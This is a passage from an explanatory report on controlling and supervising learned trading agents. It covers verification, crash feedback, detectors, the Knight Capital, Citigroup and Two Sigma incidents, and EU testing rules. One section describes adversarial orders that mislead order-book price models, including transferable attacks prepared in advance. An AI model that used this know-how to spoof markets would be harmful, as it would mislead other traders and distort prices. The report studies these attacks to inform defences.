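For a larger network, a tool can calculate the range of each unit layer by layer, using the ranges from the previous layer. This is fast, but the ranges become too wide because the method doesn't account for units sharing inputs. Suppose a second unit calculates max(0, a + b), which lies between 0.5 and 0.9 for the original inputs, and the network subtracts it from the first unit. The first unit is at most 1.1 and the second is at least 0.5, so the fast method gives a maximum difference of 0.6. But the first unit reaches 1.1 only when a is 0.6 and b is 0.1, and the second is then 0.7, so the true maximum is 0.4.

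The fast method therefore can't prove a cap of 0.5 even though the cap holds. Halving the range of each of the two inputs fixes this. It produces four smaller boxes, each needing its own calculation, and the highest estimate for any of them is 0.5, so the proof succeeds. With 300 inputs, about as many as Aiden Arrival uses, halving every range would produce 2³⁰⁰ boxes, a number with 91 digits.

Modern tools avoid most of this work. They divide a range only where the estimate is too loose, often into one case where a unit's output is zero and another where it is positive. In the worst case, the work still grows exponentially with the size of the network. Researchers have proven properties of control networks with a few hundred units over wide ranges of inputs. For image classifiers with millions of weights, proofs usually cover only tiny changes to one image at a time.

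Some trading policies are small by these standards. *FineFT* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used networks with 128 hidden units to trade cryptocurrency futures. Their size alone would probably not prevent verification, but they take about 300 market indicators as inputs, which could make proofs over wide input ranges difficult. A policy with memory is harder to verify because its action depends on a sequence of inputs, and the proof has to cover every sequence. Developers also have to repeat the proof each time they retrain the policy.

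### Why "does not worsen a crash" is harder

A cap on orders restricts only the policy. Whether the policy makes a crash worse also depends on how the market responds to its orders.

Suppose an agent sells 50 shares for every cent that the price has just fallen. Bad news pushes the price down by ten cents, so the agent sells 500 shares. If buyers want 500 shares at each price, the sale pushes the price down by another cent, and the agent sells 50 more. Each further sale is smaller than the last. If no new buyers arrive, the total fall is:

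total fall = first fall / (1 − k/d)

Here k is the number of shares the agent sells for each cent the price falls, and d is the number of shares buyers want at each price. The formula applies as long as k is smaller than d.

| Shares wanted at each price | Total fall after a ten-cent drop |
|---|---|
| 500 | 11.1 cents |
| 100 | 20 cents |
| 50 | No limit in this model |

The policy is the same in all three markets, and none of its orders exceeds 500 shares, so a cap of 1,000 shares per order would not block any of them. But in the thinnest market, every sale lowers the price by another ten cents, which triggers another sale.

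The size of the fall also depends on other traders. Two agents with this policy together sell 100 shares for each cent the price falls. In a market with 100 shares at each price, one agent alone would double the fall, but two would make it continue without limit. A proof that an agent will not worsen a crash therefore needs assumptions about market depth, how quickly buyers return and what other programs will do. Like the worst-case guarantee in robust training, it holds only for markets that fit those assumptions.

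A limit on the agent's total sales would at least stop the spiral. If buyers want 50 shares at each price and the agent may sell no more than 1,000, it can push the price down by 20 cents before it has to stop. The damage still depends on depth, since the same 1,000 shares would move the price by only two cents in the deep book.

### Small changes that mislead a model

Some inputs that look ordinary are dangerous. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) showed that small changes to an order book can mislead models that predict prices. The models were supervised, not RL policies, but a trading policy that receives such forecasts would also receive their errors.

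The researchers trained three kinds of model on 2019 order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia to predict whether a share's price would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers then added simulated orders to the historical data and searched for the ones that would cause the most errors.

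The added orders cut one neural network's accuracy on Ford stock from 37% to 7%, although they made up less than 1% of the shares on the book. Randomly chosen orders with a far larger budget lowered it by only about three percentage points. A developer who tests a model by adding random noise could therefore conclude that it is very stable and miss the inputs that reduce its accuracy most.

This test assumed an attacker who knew the model and the future order book, which no real trader could. In a more realistic test, the researchers prepared the changes in advance from past data. These changes altered about 10% to 40% of the Ford predictions they targeted, all of which had been correct. The same changes also worked on models other than the one used to prepare them. A firm that uses a second model as a safeguard may therefore get little protection if both models learned from similar data.

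The experiment also shows why a failed search for errors is weak evidence of safety. Networks with memory resisted the first test better than the other neural networks, but the changes prepared in advance misled them the most. Goldblum and colleagues suspect that the search in the first test missed their weaknesses. Although a search can prove that a weakness exists, only verification can rule out weaknesses within a given range.

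The models for Nvidia stock mostly resisted the altered data, with accuracy falling by at most eight percentage points. The researchers attribute this to the stock's high price and lower trading volume, which made it difficult to alter the data with small, cheap changes. This protection depends on market conditions and could disappear if they change. A share split, for instance, would lower the price per share without any change to the model.

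These experiments used historical data, so other traders could not react to the added orders. The models were also deliberately simple, so their error rates are weak evidence about the systems that trading firms use. A later paper, *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020), reached a similar result with three other prediction models and real stock data. It also tested several defences, discussed their limits, and concluded that the risk is much higher than people had expected.

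Goldblum and colleagues suggest using the search for misleading inputs as a test before deployment. Developers can also include such inputs in training. RBC Borealis similarly trained RL trading agents in a simulator against an opponent that learned to disturb them. Such training protects best against the kinds of disturbance the opponent tried.

Verification can provide a stronger defence against small input changes. In the one-unit example, if a and b each change by at most 0.01, the order changes by at most 0.03. These guarantees quickly weaken in deeper networks: if each of four layers can triple a change, an input change of 0.01 could in theory alter the output by 0.81. The network that did so badly on Ford has about 240 million weights, judging by its published dimensions, so a useful proof would be very difficult.

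Developers can also choose inputs that cost money to fake, such as completed trades, instead of waiting orders, which a spoofer can cancel. But a policy that ignores waiting orders loses real information about supply and demand. Limits on the agent's actions help whichever inputs it uses, because someone who misleads the share seller can at worst make it sell its remaining shares at a bad time.

### Agents that stop when inputs look unfamiliar

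In FineFT, Qin and colleagues used learned detectors, which can catch unusual combinations of inputs that a range check would miss. They trained several RL policies on a year of data, picked the most profitable one for each of five market types, such as rising, falling and sideways markets, and then trained a detector for each type.

Each detector is a neural network that compresses the market indicators into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the originals. The reconstruction is accurate for data like its training data, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar market. Every five minutes, the system compares recent conditions with the five market types and hands control to the policy for the closest one. If even the closest match is too poor, a hand-written rule takes over. The rule opens no new positions and closes an existing one only if the trade's drawdown exceeds 5%.

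The researchers tested the system on four cryptocurrencies from June to December 2023, with five times leverage, which multiplies gains and losses. They compared it with 12 other strategies. The table shows the total return followed by the largest drawdown.

| Asset | FineFT | Most profitable rival |
|---|---|---|
| BNB | 84% / 15% | 87% / 35% |
| Bitcoin | 77% / 24% | 33% / 43% |
| Ether | 39% / 17% | 49% / 48% |
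| DOT | 18% / 22% | 220% / 32% |

On each asset, FineFT had a smaller drawdown than the rival that was most profitable on that asset. This comparison favors the rivals, because nobody could have known in advance which one would do best. For example, the strategy that made 220% on DOT lost 75% on Ether.

Qin and colleagues write that FineFT had the lowest risk on all four assets, but their results contradict this. One rival had drawdowns of only 5% on DOT and 6% on Ether. It took almost no risk and still lost money on both, so a small drawdown alone doesn't show that a system can detect danger.

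The detector seems to have helped. Without it, FineFT started well but lost money when markets became unfamiliar. The new conditions matched all five market types about equally badly, so the system kept switching between policies and paid transaction costs each time. In July 2023, FineFT closed a BNB position before the price fell further, although the policy in charge had given no signal to sell. The researchers selected this single example, and they describe the rule as closing a position only after a drawdown of more than 5%, so the result was partly due to the stop-loss.

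Another test supports this. Loosening the stop-loss from 5% to 10% raised FineFT's largest drawdown on Bitcoin from 24% to 42%, almost the same as the most profitable rival's. The researchers describe the system as fairly insensitive to such settings, but this is a large difference for anyone worried about losses. Much of FineFT's safety evidently came from the stop-loss, a fixed limit that involves no learning.

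### What the detector misses

The detector examines only the inputs, so it can't detect when the same inputs start to be followed by different price movements. Qin and colleagues' data contain an example. They summarised the indicators in a single number and tracked one of its values over several weeks. In mid-October, prices tended to fall after this value appeared, but from the end of October to the end of November they tended to rise. A detector that had learned this value in October would have classified the November market as familiar.

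The share seller had the same problem when it waited for buyers in the thin market. To detect this kind of change, a firm has to compare results with expectations. It could record how quickly depth usually recovers and raise an alarm when recovery takes much longer. Such an alarm always comes late because it is triggered only after something has gone wrong.

Deliberately misleading inputs may also escape the detector. Goldblum and colleagues found misleading changes too small for a person to notice, and a network that measures how unusual the whole input looks might not detect them either. A more sensitive detector would catch more of them but also produce more false alarms.

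### The cost of false alarms

On DOT, FineFT changed its position only twice in about seven months, so its 18% return is little evidence of skill. The researchers had tuned the detector's threshold on earlier data, and it was much stricter for DOT than for the other assets, which may explain why FineFT traded so little. This caution made it earn far less than the best rival. But nine of the 12 rivals lost money on DOT, so staying out of the market was better than following most of them.

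It is unclear whether these were false alarms. Polkadot, the network behind DOT, announced a major update during the test, so the market may really have changed. An alarm can correctly detect a change and still be costly if the policy would have handled it. Qin and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, and measuring one would require deciding which unfamiliar markets were dangerous.

On Bitcoin, the conservative rule was used for most of the test, and it was used more often as the market moved further from the training and validation data. A detector should behave this way when a market gradually changes, but the learned policies were mostly switched off as a result, and the firm would have to retrain them to get much use out of them.

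The right response to an alarm depends on the agent's task. A speculator can close its position and wait. A better fallback for the share seller is the fixed schedule of 500 shares every three minutes, because waiting is the mistake the alarm is supposed to prevent. A market maker that stops quoting protects itself but makes the order book thinner for everyone else. If many market makers use similar detectors, they may all withdraw at once and worsen the disturbance that set off their alarms.

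Dangerous days are rare, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose five of a year's 250 trading days are dangerous. A detector that catches all five but also raises an alarm on 5% of the other 245 days will produce about 17 alarms, 12 of them false. If each alarm stops the agent automatically, the agent will be stopped unnecessarily about 12 times. If a trader decides whether to stop it, the trader will learn over the year that most alarms can be ignored.

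## Human supervision in three trading incidents

Knight Capital, Citigroup and Two Sigma each lost control of a trading program or a forecasting model. Regulators investigated all three cases and published what the staff saw and did, in two cases almost minute by minute. This makes the cases good evidence on human supervision, although none is known to have involved reinforcement learning.

### Knight Capital's missed server

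Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares in 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed Knight's failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a case Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, took customers' orders and sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had traded the full amount. It still contained Power Peg, a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anyone switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending orders to exchanges after the customer's order was complete.

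In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August. It was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight's systems sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that named SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

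When trading opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg and kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's systems detected that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS never received this information. In 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares.

Senior staff saw a large position building up at the market open in an account for trades that the systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and its figures became inaccurate when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the new position came from.

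Technology staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Undoing the latest change is a natural response to a new fault, but in this case it activated Power Peg on those servers too.

When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

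### The duties Knight breached

The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges, whether they trade for customers or themselves. It requires controls "reasonably designed" to limit the risks of that access. The SEC found that Knight had breached several parts of the rule.

| Duty | What the SEC found |
|---|---|
| Block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits | Knight had no firm-wide limit that could stop orders automatically |
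| Block erroneous orders, including duplicates | SMARS, the last point before the market, had no adequate check |
| Maintain and document controls and procedures | The written description was incomplete, and Knight had no procedures for installing router code or handling an incident |
| Review the controls regularly | The reviews did not consider that SMARS might malfunction |
| Have the chief executive certify each year that the controls comply | The certificate said only that Knight had "processes" to comply |

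Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). That is less than 3% of what the incident cost the firm.

Some of the missing controls existed elsewhere at Knight. One trading group had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded a set limit on profits and losses. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to produce live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised Knight's habit of preventing only the exact problem that had just occurred.

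The rule's limits on orders would also work for a learned policy, because they do not depend on how a program chooses its orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2 million a second that morning, so an enforced account limit would have stopped the router almost at once. But capital limits catch only errors that produce large positions, so they could miss an agent that manipulates a benchmark with small trades.

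### A $58 million order becomes $444 billion

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London-based securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset some of the risk the bank had taken on from a client's trade. The order form had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

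The trader did check the order's size, using a figure calculated by multiplying the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price and the screen showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

The *Final Notice* (2024) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK markets, describes what happened to the basket. The FCA's rounded figures do not add up exactly.

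| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks stop the largest orders | −58 | −$248bn |
| The execution system rejects orders because of missing data or closed markets | −7 | −$7bn |
| The algorithm starts selling | 284 | $189bn |
| Further controls suspend orders during the sale | −242 | −$163bn |
| Orders still free to trade | 42 | $24.6bn |

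Traders can dismiss a soft block, which is only a warning, but they cannot override a hard block. EU rules require blocks that a trader cannot lift alone. Citigroup's hard blocks applied to each share order separately and stopped any that exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares. Its London firm had no hard block on the total value of a basket. The equivalent desk in New York had used such a block since 2013, and that block would have cancelled the whole order.

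The algorithm that received the remaining $189 billion divides large orders into small ones and spreads them over the day. It worked as intended but could not detect that the order was a mistake. Its gradual selling also limited the damage.

At 09:07, the trader opened a risk system, expecting it to show that the bank had a bet of about $1.075 billion on rising share prices. It instead showed a bet of $800 million on falling prices, and the figure was growing fast. The trader found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares in almost 14 minutes. A broad index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the start of the selling. Citigroup lost $48 million.

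The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, fined it another £33.9 million.

### Hundreds of warnings

Before the order left the trader's screen, a pop-up listed 711 warnings. It showed 18 at a time, and the trader could dismiss all the soft warnings with one click, without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the most useful warning, about the total value of the basket, was at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing price feed, it showed only a message that the total could not be found. A second pop-up then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

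This looks like warning fatigue, in which people stop reading alarms because most are harmless. Citigroup had evidence of the problem 18 months earlier, in November 2020, when a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up that would have revealed a software error. The trader said afterwards that traders often received the pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. In August 2020, internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides in this system were appropriate. A firm that counted overrides would learn which warnings its traders almost always dismiss, and could then recalibrate or remove them.

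The people monitoring the algorithm also received warnings. Each of the 284 orders triggered an alert because it exceeded $25 million. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the order. That desk mainly looked after external clients, who were now asking why the market was falling. Its staff phoned colleagues and read newswires to find the cause, while their own monitoring system linked the alerts to a single trader. A third team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team e-mailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

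A single alert reporting that one trader had just sent 284 orders worth $189 billion would have been much harder to miss. Citigroup's monitoring already had a similar weakness in 2018, when it presented alerts without ranking them by size.

One of the controls had also become outdated. It suspended trading in a share once the price had moved too far from the price when the order arrived. In March 2020, Citigroup raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because Covid had made prices more volatile, and then didn't review it for more than two years. On 2 May 2022, the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more of them and reduced the sales. The higher threshold may have made sense in March 2020, but Citigroup left it in place after the market changed again. Firms could avoid this by giving every loosened limit an expiry date.

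A control can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021, Citigroup switched off some checks that it considered redundant, and a software bug also disabled its check for duplicate orders. Four months later, the router began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for the same share. The exchange noticed at 14:27, and Citigroup had stopped the orders by 14:45, after more than a million had been sent. Citigroup's own monitors had missed the orders because the alerts came from the disabled check. The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately. Sending an extremely large test order through the whole chain in a test environment could have revealed the missing basket limit.

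### Two Sigma's altered models

Two Sigma is a New York investment firm that trades on the forecasts of computer models. In January 2025, it settled charges that it had failed to address known vulnerabilities in those models (SEC, 2025). Numerous employees had unrestricted access to a database that stored some models' parameters, the numbers that determine how a model turns data into a forecast. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025), staff had pointed out the weakness, but the firm took four years to address it.

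In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* (2025), the US Attorney's Office in Manhattan alleges that Jian Wu, who worked at Two Sigma, secretly changed the parameters of his models between 2021 and 2023, after the firm had approved them. The models were supposed to produce new forecasts, but according to the SEC's separate complaint, the changes made them effectively replicate the forecasts of other Two Sigma models.

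These are allegations, and Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges in September 2025. In a 2023 court filing, he blamed the losses on the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and its investment decisions, and said that researchers commonly changed their models without approval. If that is true, his changes would hardly have stood out in a log among so many other unapproved ones.

A copied forecast can do harm even when the original is good. A firm that averages two equally accurate forecasts with independent errors reduces the typical error by about 29%. If the second forecast is a copy of the first, the error stays the same, but the firm believes it has two independent forecasts and may place a larger bet. This fits the SEC's claim that Two Sigma bought and sold securities in amounts and concentrations that differed from its intended strategies.

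The SEC says the changes harmed certain clients by at least $165 million, a figure that excludes clients whose results were unaffected or improved. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. Wu received about $23 million for one year's work, partly because his models seemed to add something new.

Reviewers approved a model before its release, so they could not see later changes to its parameters. Prosecutors also allege that Wu tested his models on data that was misleading about how they would perform. Monitoring each model's accuracy might not have helped, since a model that copies an accurate forecast is also accurate. Stempel reported that authorities told Reuters employees began to uncover the scheme in 2023, when they noticed that Wu's models were more strongly correlated with other models than expected. Wu then allegedly made more unauthorised changes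 to hide the earlier ones. If so, the firm had still not locked the parameters after it started to investigate.

### Detecting a changed policy

Unauthorised changes to a frozen learned policy are easy to detect. A firm can compute a fingerprint of the approved weights, a short code that changes if even one weight does. Before trading opens each morning, the firm can compare this code with the fingerprint of the live policy. The person who runs the comparison must not be able to edit the weights. The firm also has to fingerprint everything around the network, such as the order limits and the code that prepares the inputs.

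Comparing fingerprints doesn't work for a policy that retrains every night, because its fingerprint is supposed to change. The firm would have to check the policy's behaviour instead. It could run the approved and new versions on the same 1,000 recorded market states and compare their orders. If the new version sells twice as much as the approved one in thin markets, somebody should review it again before it trades. The comparison covers only those 1,000 states, and an employee who knows them could keep the policy's orders the same in those states while changing its behaviour elsewhere, so the firm should keep some of the states secret.

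The correlation check that exposed the problem at Two Sigma would also be useful here. It could reveal a tampered policy, or two untampered policies that have learned the same strategy and will lose money at the same time.

### An error or a sound response?

At Knight and Citigroup, a person had decided beforehand how much to trade, and a simple check could have compared the orders with that amount.

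An execution agent also has such a reference number, because the client sets the total, but the client doesn't set the timing or size of each sale. Suppose the share-selling agent usually sells 500 shares at a time and suddenly sells 1,500. It may have responded correctly to a large new buyer. Or the price feed may have failed, as it did at Citigroup, and the network received −1 as the spread. The network produces an order size either way, so a supervisor who sees only the order can't tell which happened.

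The supervisor should check the inputs first, since a missing or impossible value allows a decision within seconds. If the inputs are normal, they need to know how much the agent usually sells in similar conditions. A policy that trades for the firm's own profit is harder to judge, because it sets its own trading volume and there is no client order to compare it with.

A learned policy that sends an order every second can't wait for a person to read a soft warning, so the firm has to either turn the warning into a hard block or let the order through and alert a supervisor afterwards. A hard block will sometimes stop a good order in an unusual market, where a learned policy might be most valuable. Alerts sent afterwards can form a list of warnings like the one Citigroup's trader dismissed.

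Acting on warnings probably becomes the hardest of the three tasks with a learned policy. A kill switch works the same way whatever produced the orders, and fingerprints reveal changes to a frozen policy. But to judge a warning, the supervisor has to know what the policy should have done, and often nobody has worked that out.

### The cost of stopping

A kill switch leaves the firm with the positions it already has. Knight's loss came from unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold, and was about 7% of that total. Stopping earlier would have helped mainly by leaving Knight with smaller positions.

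Stopping a program that works can also be expensive. Citigroup's trader was hedging a client trade expected to leave the bank with an exposure of about $1.075 billion. If a supervisor halts a legitimate hedge for an exposure of that size, the bank loses $10.75 million for every 1% that prices fall before hedging resumes.

When a market maker stops trading, other traders bear part of the cost. Suppose buyers want 500 shares at each one-cent price step, and one market maker's orders account for 300 of them. If it withdraws, a sale of 1,000 shares uses up five price levels instead of two, and the average discount from the best price rises from half a cent to two cents. A market-wide kill switch would remove many market makers at once.

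Supervisors therefore have to weigh the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the program really is malfunctioning, L the extra loss if they let a faulty program run while they investigate, and C the cost of stopping a sound one. Stopping is the better choice if:

p > C / (C + L)

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so leaving the router running during a ten-minute investigation would have cost about $100 million. If an unnecessary stop had cost $1 million, Knight should have stopped the router as soon as the probability of a fault exceeded 1%. Its staff already had evidence of a much higher probability when the market opened. A learned market maker, by contrast, might lose $20,000 in ten minutes in a market where an unnecessary stop costs $80,000. Stopping it is then worthwhile only if the probability of a fault exceeds 80%, and the supervisor may have no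 way to estimate that probability.

These invented costs also leave out losses to other traders. A firm that counts only its own money will let a faulty program run too long if the program mainly hurts others, and it may switch off a sound market maker too readily.

Firms can make this choice easier by having options other than a full stop, such as a mode in which the program may place only orders that reduce its position. A market maker that holds 2,000 shares could then sell them but not buy more. This would suit a policy that is building up a position for unclear reasons, and it keeps some of the market maker's quotes in the order book. It would not help with the share seller, because all of its orders already reduce its position.

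### What oversight staff need to know

The FCA found that the team monitoring Citigroup's algorithm was understaffed. One position had been vacant for a year, and the region had too few people with the necessary skills and experience. The desk that covered for the team knew how to look after clients' orders but did not normally monitor suspended orders from the bank's own traders. In another Citigroup system, traders changed a limit on order value about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed.

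Anyone watching Knight's monitoring screen had to know the position limits by heart to notice when one was exceeded. The technicians knew how to change the software during trading but didn't understand it well enough to foresee that their change would make things worse. They also lacked guidance, which the SEC said they clearly needed, on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The people who did notice something wrong knew what to expect. Citigroup's trader knew roughly what the bank's exposure should be, and Two Sigma's employees knew how strongly the models should correlate. They did not need to read the program's code to find the problem. Supervisors of a learned policy would gain similar knowledge by predicting its orders before each stress test.

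The three enforcement cases suggest that firms should separate the decision to stop trading from the diagnosis. Knight's staff looked for the cause while the orders continued. That cause was a file missing from one server, and a neural network's mistake could take far longer to explain. Supervisors of a learned policy therefore need the authority to stop it before anyone knows what is wrong. The cases can't show how often supervision works, because a trader who catches an error in time rarely becomes the subject of a public investigation.

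## The EU's testing and control rules

An EU investment firm that wants to trade with a learned policy must follow the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6. The regulation has applied since January 2018 and adds detail to MiFID II, the main EU law on investment firms and trading venues. Neither law deals specifically with AI, so the firm using the share-selling agent has the same duties as a firm whose program follows a written schedule.

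### From the test environment to live trading

Under Article 5, the firm must have a clearly defined method for developing and testing the agent, and a person designated by senior management must authorise its release. The method must ensure that the agent "does not behave in an unintended manner", doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and continues to work effectively in stressed markets. The first of these requirements is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because designers who leave the agent's behaviour to training may have no detailed intention to compare that behaviour with. The firm could write down what it expects, for example that the agent never falls more than 1,000 shares behind an even schedule, but the article doesn't explicitly require this.

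Article 6 requires a conformance test, which checks that the agent works properly with the exchange's systems and processes its data correctly, so an agent that waits too long in thin markets would pass. Article 7 requires the firm to test for unintended behaviour in an environment separate from its live systems. The firm may use an exchange's or a vendor's environment but remains fully responsible for the testing. It must also adapt its methods to the market where the agent will trade. Neither article requires test prices to respond to the agent's orders, so a firm might use recorded prices and miss an agent that reacts to its own market impact.

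Article 8 requires the firm to release the agent cautiously, with limits set beforehand on the number of assets it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it uses. The share seller might start with one heavily traded share on one exchange. A few quiet weeks there could reveal coding errors but would provide little evidence of how the agent would behave in a crash. If the firm then let the agent sell less heavily traded shares, the firm itself would cause a distribution shift.

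Once the agent is live, Article 15 requires automatic checks on the price, value and size of its orders and on the number of messages it sends. It also requires a throttle, which disables the system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee switches it back on. The firm must adjust its market and credit risk limits when liquidity affects the impact of its orders. This partly answers the objection that a cap of 1,000 shares treats thin and deep order books alike, but the duty covers only the firm's risk limits, not the cap on a single order.

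Under Article 16, the trader in charge of the agent and an independent risk control function must both monitor it in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the relevant event. The share seller errs at minute 24 by doing nothing, so the firm would get an alert only if it had defined a missed sale as an event.

Article 12 requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Cancelling orders would still leave the pension fund with 6,000 unsold shares. Article 14 addresses this by requiring a plan for managing the remaining orders and positions. The firm must be able to shut the agent down without creating disorderly trading.

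Article 13 requires the firm to use automated surveillance of all its trading to detect market manipulation. When the firm investigates an alert, it must compare the suspicious trades with its other relevant activities. For the benchmark agent, this comparison could uncover the outside contract that made the losing trades worthwhile. But the comparison happens only after an alert, and the agent might not trigger one because each of its orders looked ordinary.

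### Twice the peak volume

The firm must review its algorithms, controls and compliance once a year. Article 9 makes the risk management function responsible for the validation report. If the firm has internal auditors, they must audit the report. Senior management must approve it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies.

The review includes the stress test in Article 10. The firm runs its systems at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This measures whether the computers, order checks and kill switch can keep up. It doesn't measure how a policy behaves in an unfamiliar market, so the share seller could pass the test and still wait for buyers who never return.

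Even as a test of capacity, the formula has a gap, because an annual test that looks back six months can ignore half the year. Suppose a firm handled 5 million messages on its busiest day in March, during a crisis, and no more than 2 million on any day in the second half of the year. If it runs the test at the end of December, it needs to show that it can handle 4 million, fewer than it received in March. (These figures are invented, and the article doesn't specify whether firms should measure the peak by the day or by the second.)

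Article 10 also requires more generally that systems withstand "increased order flows or market stresses", and Article 5 requires algorithms to keep working in stressed markets. A firm that tested only volume would have trouble claiming it had met all its duties. But the regulation gives figures only for volume and leaves firms to choose the other scenarios and decide what "effectively" means. For the share seller, a reasonable standard might be to finish within the hour at no more than twice the cost of an even schedule. The agent that waits in the thin market would fall far short of that standard.

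### What ESMA expects of learning programs

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (26 February 2026) explains to national supervisors how ESMA interprets these rules. It followed a 2024 review of pre-trade controls prompted by the flash crash of May 2022, when Citigroup sold shares by mistake. The briefing is non-binding and has no "comply or explain" mechanism requiring those who depart from it to give reasons.

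According to ESMA, an algorithm must be testable and controllable. Supervisors must also be able to observe a trading strategy's behaviour and distinguish it from that of the firm's other strategies, so that they can trace disorderly trading to its source. This is difficult to apply to a system like FineFT, which switches between five learned policies. ESMA warns firms against combining too much into one strategy and against claiming to have thousands. It defines a strategy by its trading objective, so FineFT would probably count as one strategy. A proper test would then have to cover the switching as well as the five policies.

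The rules apply even when a trader approves each order, if a program chose its price, size or timing. A firm that buys a learned agent from a vendor remains responsible for it, and must understand how it works and be able to suspend it without the vendor's consent.

Firms must retest an algorithm after every material change, which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Almost any retraining may alter behaviour, so this definition seems to require a test of every retrained version. Yet the briefing also lists retraining a machine learning component among the changes after which it would be good practice to consider retesting. The two passages are hard to reconcile, and ESMA gives no numerical threshold for deciding when retraining requires a new test.

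The other examples on the list include new decision rules, new assets and new data feeds. All are changes to the program, its controls, its connections or where it trades. The list is not exhaustive, but it doesn't mention a frozen policy whose market has changed. ESMA expects firms, however, to retest their pre-trade controls after a major change in market conditions that could make those controls ineffective. It would make sense to retest the policy after such a change too, because otherwise a firm might not test it again until the next annual review.

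ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It bases this on Article 2 of RTS 6, which requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms operate. This is a broad reading of the article, and it conflicts with the view of the firms that told the AFM to judge algorithms by their orders and trades. The briefing doesn't define an adequate explanation. For the share seller, a chart of how its orders change as the spread widens and depth falls would be more useful to compliance staff than a description of the network.

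### A policy retrained every night

ESMA warns twice that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. An example with invented figures shows how this could happen to the share seller.

The firm tests the agent, approves it, and retrains it every night on the latest data. Each morning the firm runs the new version on 1,000 recorded market states, 100 of which have a thin order book. The approved version sells 500 shares in every state. The firm considers a change material if the agent's orders differ by more than 5% from those of the previous night's version.

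The market is calm for months, and whenever the order book becomes thin, buyers return within minutes. Waiting pays off, so each night's training makes the agent sell 2% less in thin markets. Its other orders stay the same. After n nights, its order in a thin market is:

order = 500 × 0.98ⁿ

The last column of the table shows what would happen if the book became thin at minute 24 and stayed thin. The agent has 6,000 shares left, makes 12 sales at three-minute intervals, and sells whatever remains when the hour ends.

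| Night | Order in a thin market | Change from tested version, thin markets | Change from tested version, all states | Cost of selling 6,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0% | 0% | $240 |
| 3 | 471 | 6% | 0.6% | $229 |
| 29 | 278 | 44% | 4.4% | $490 |
| 35 | 247 | 51% | 5.1% | $589 |
| 60 | 149 | 70% | 7.0% | $991 |

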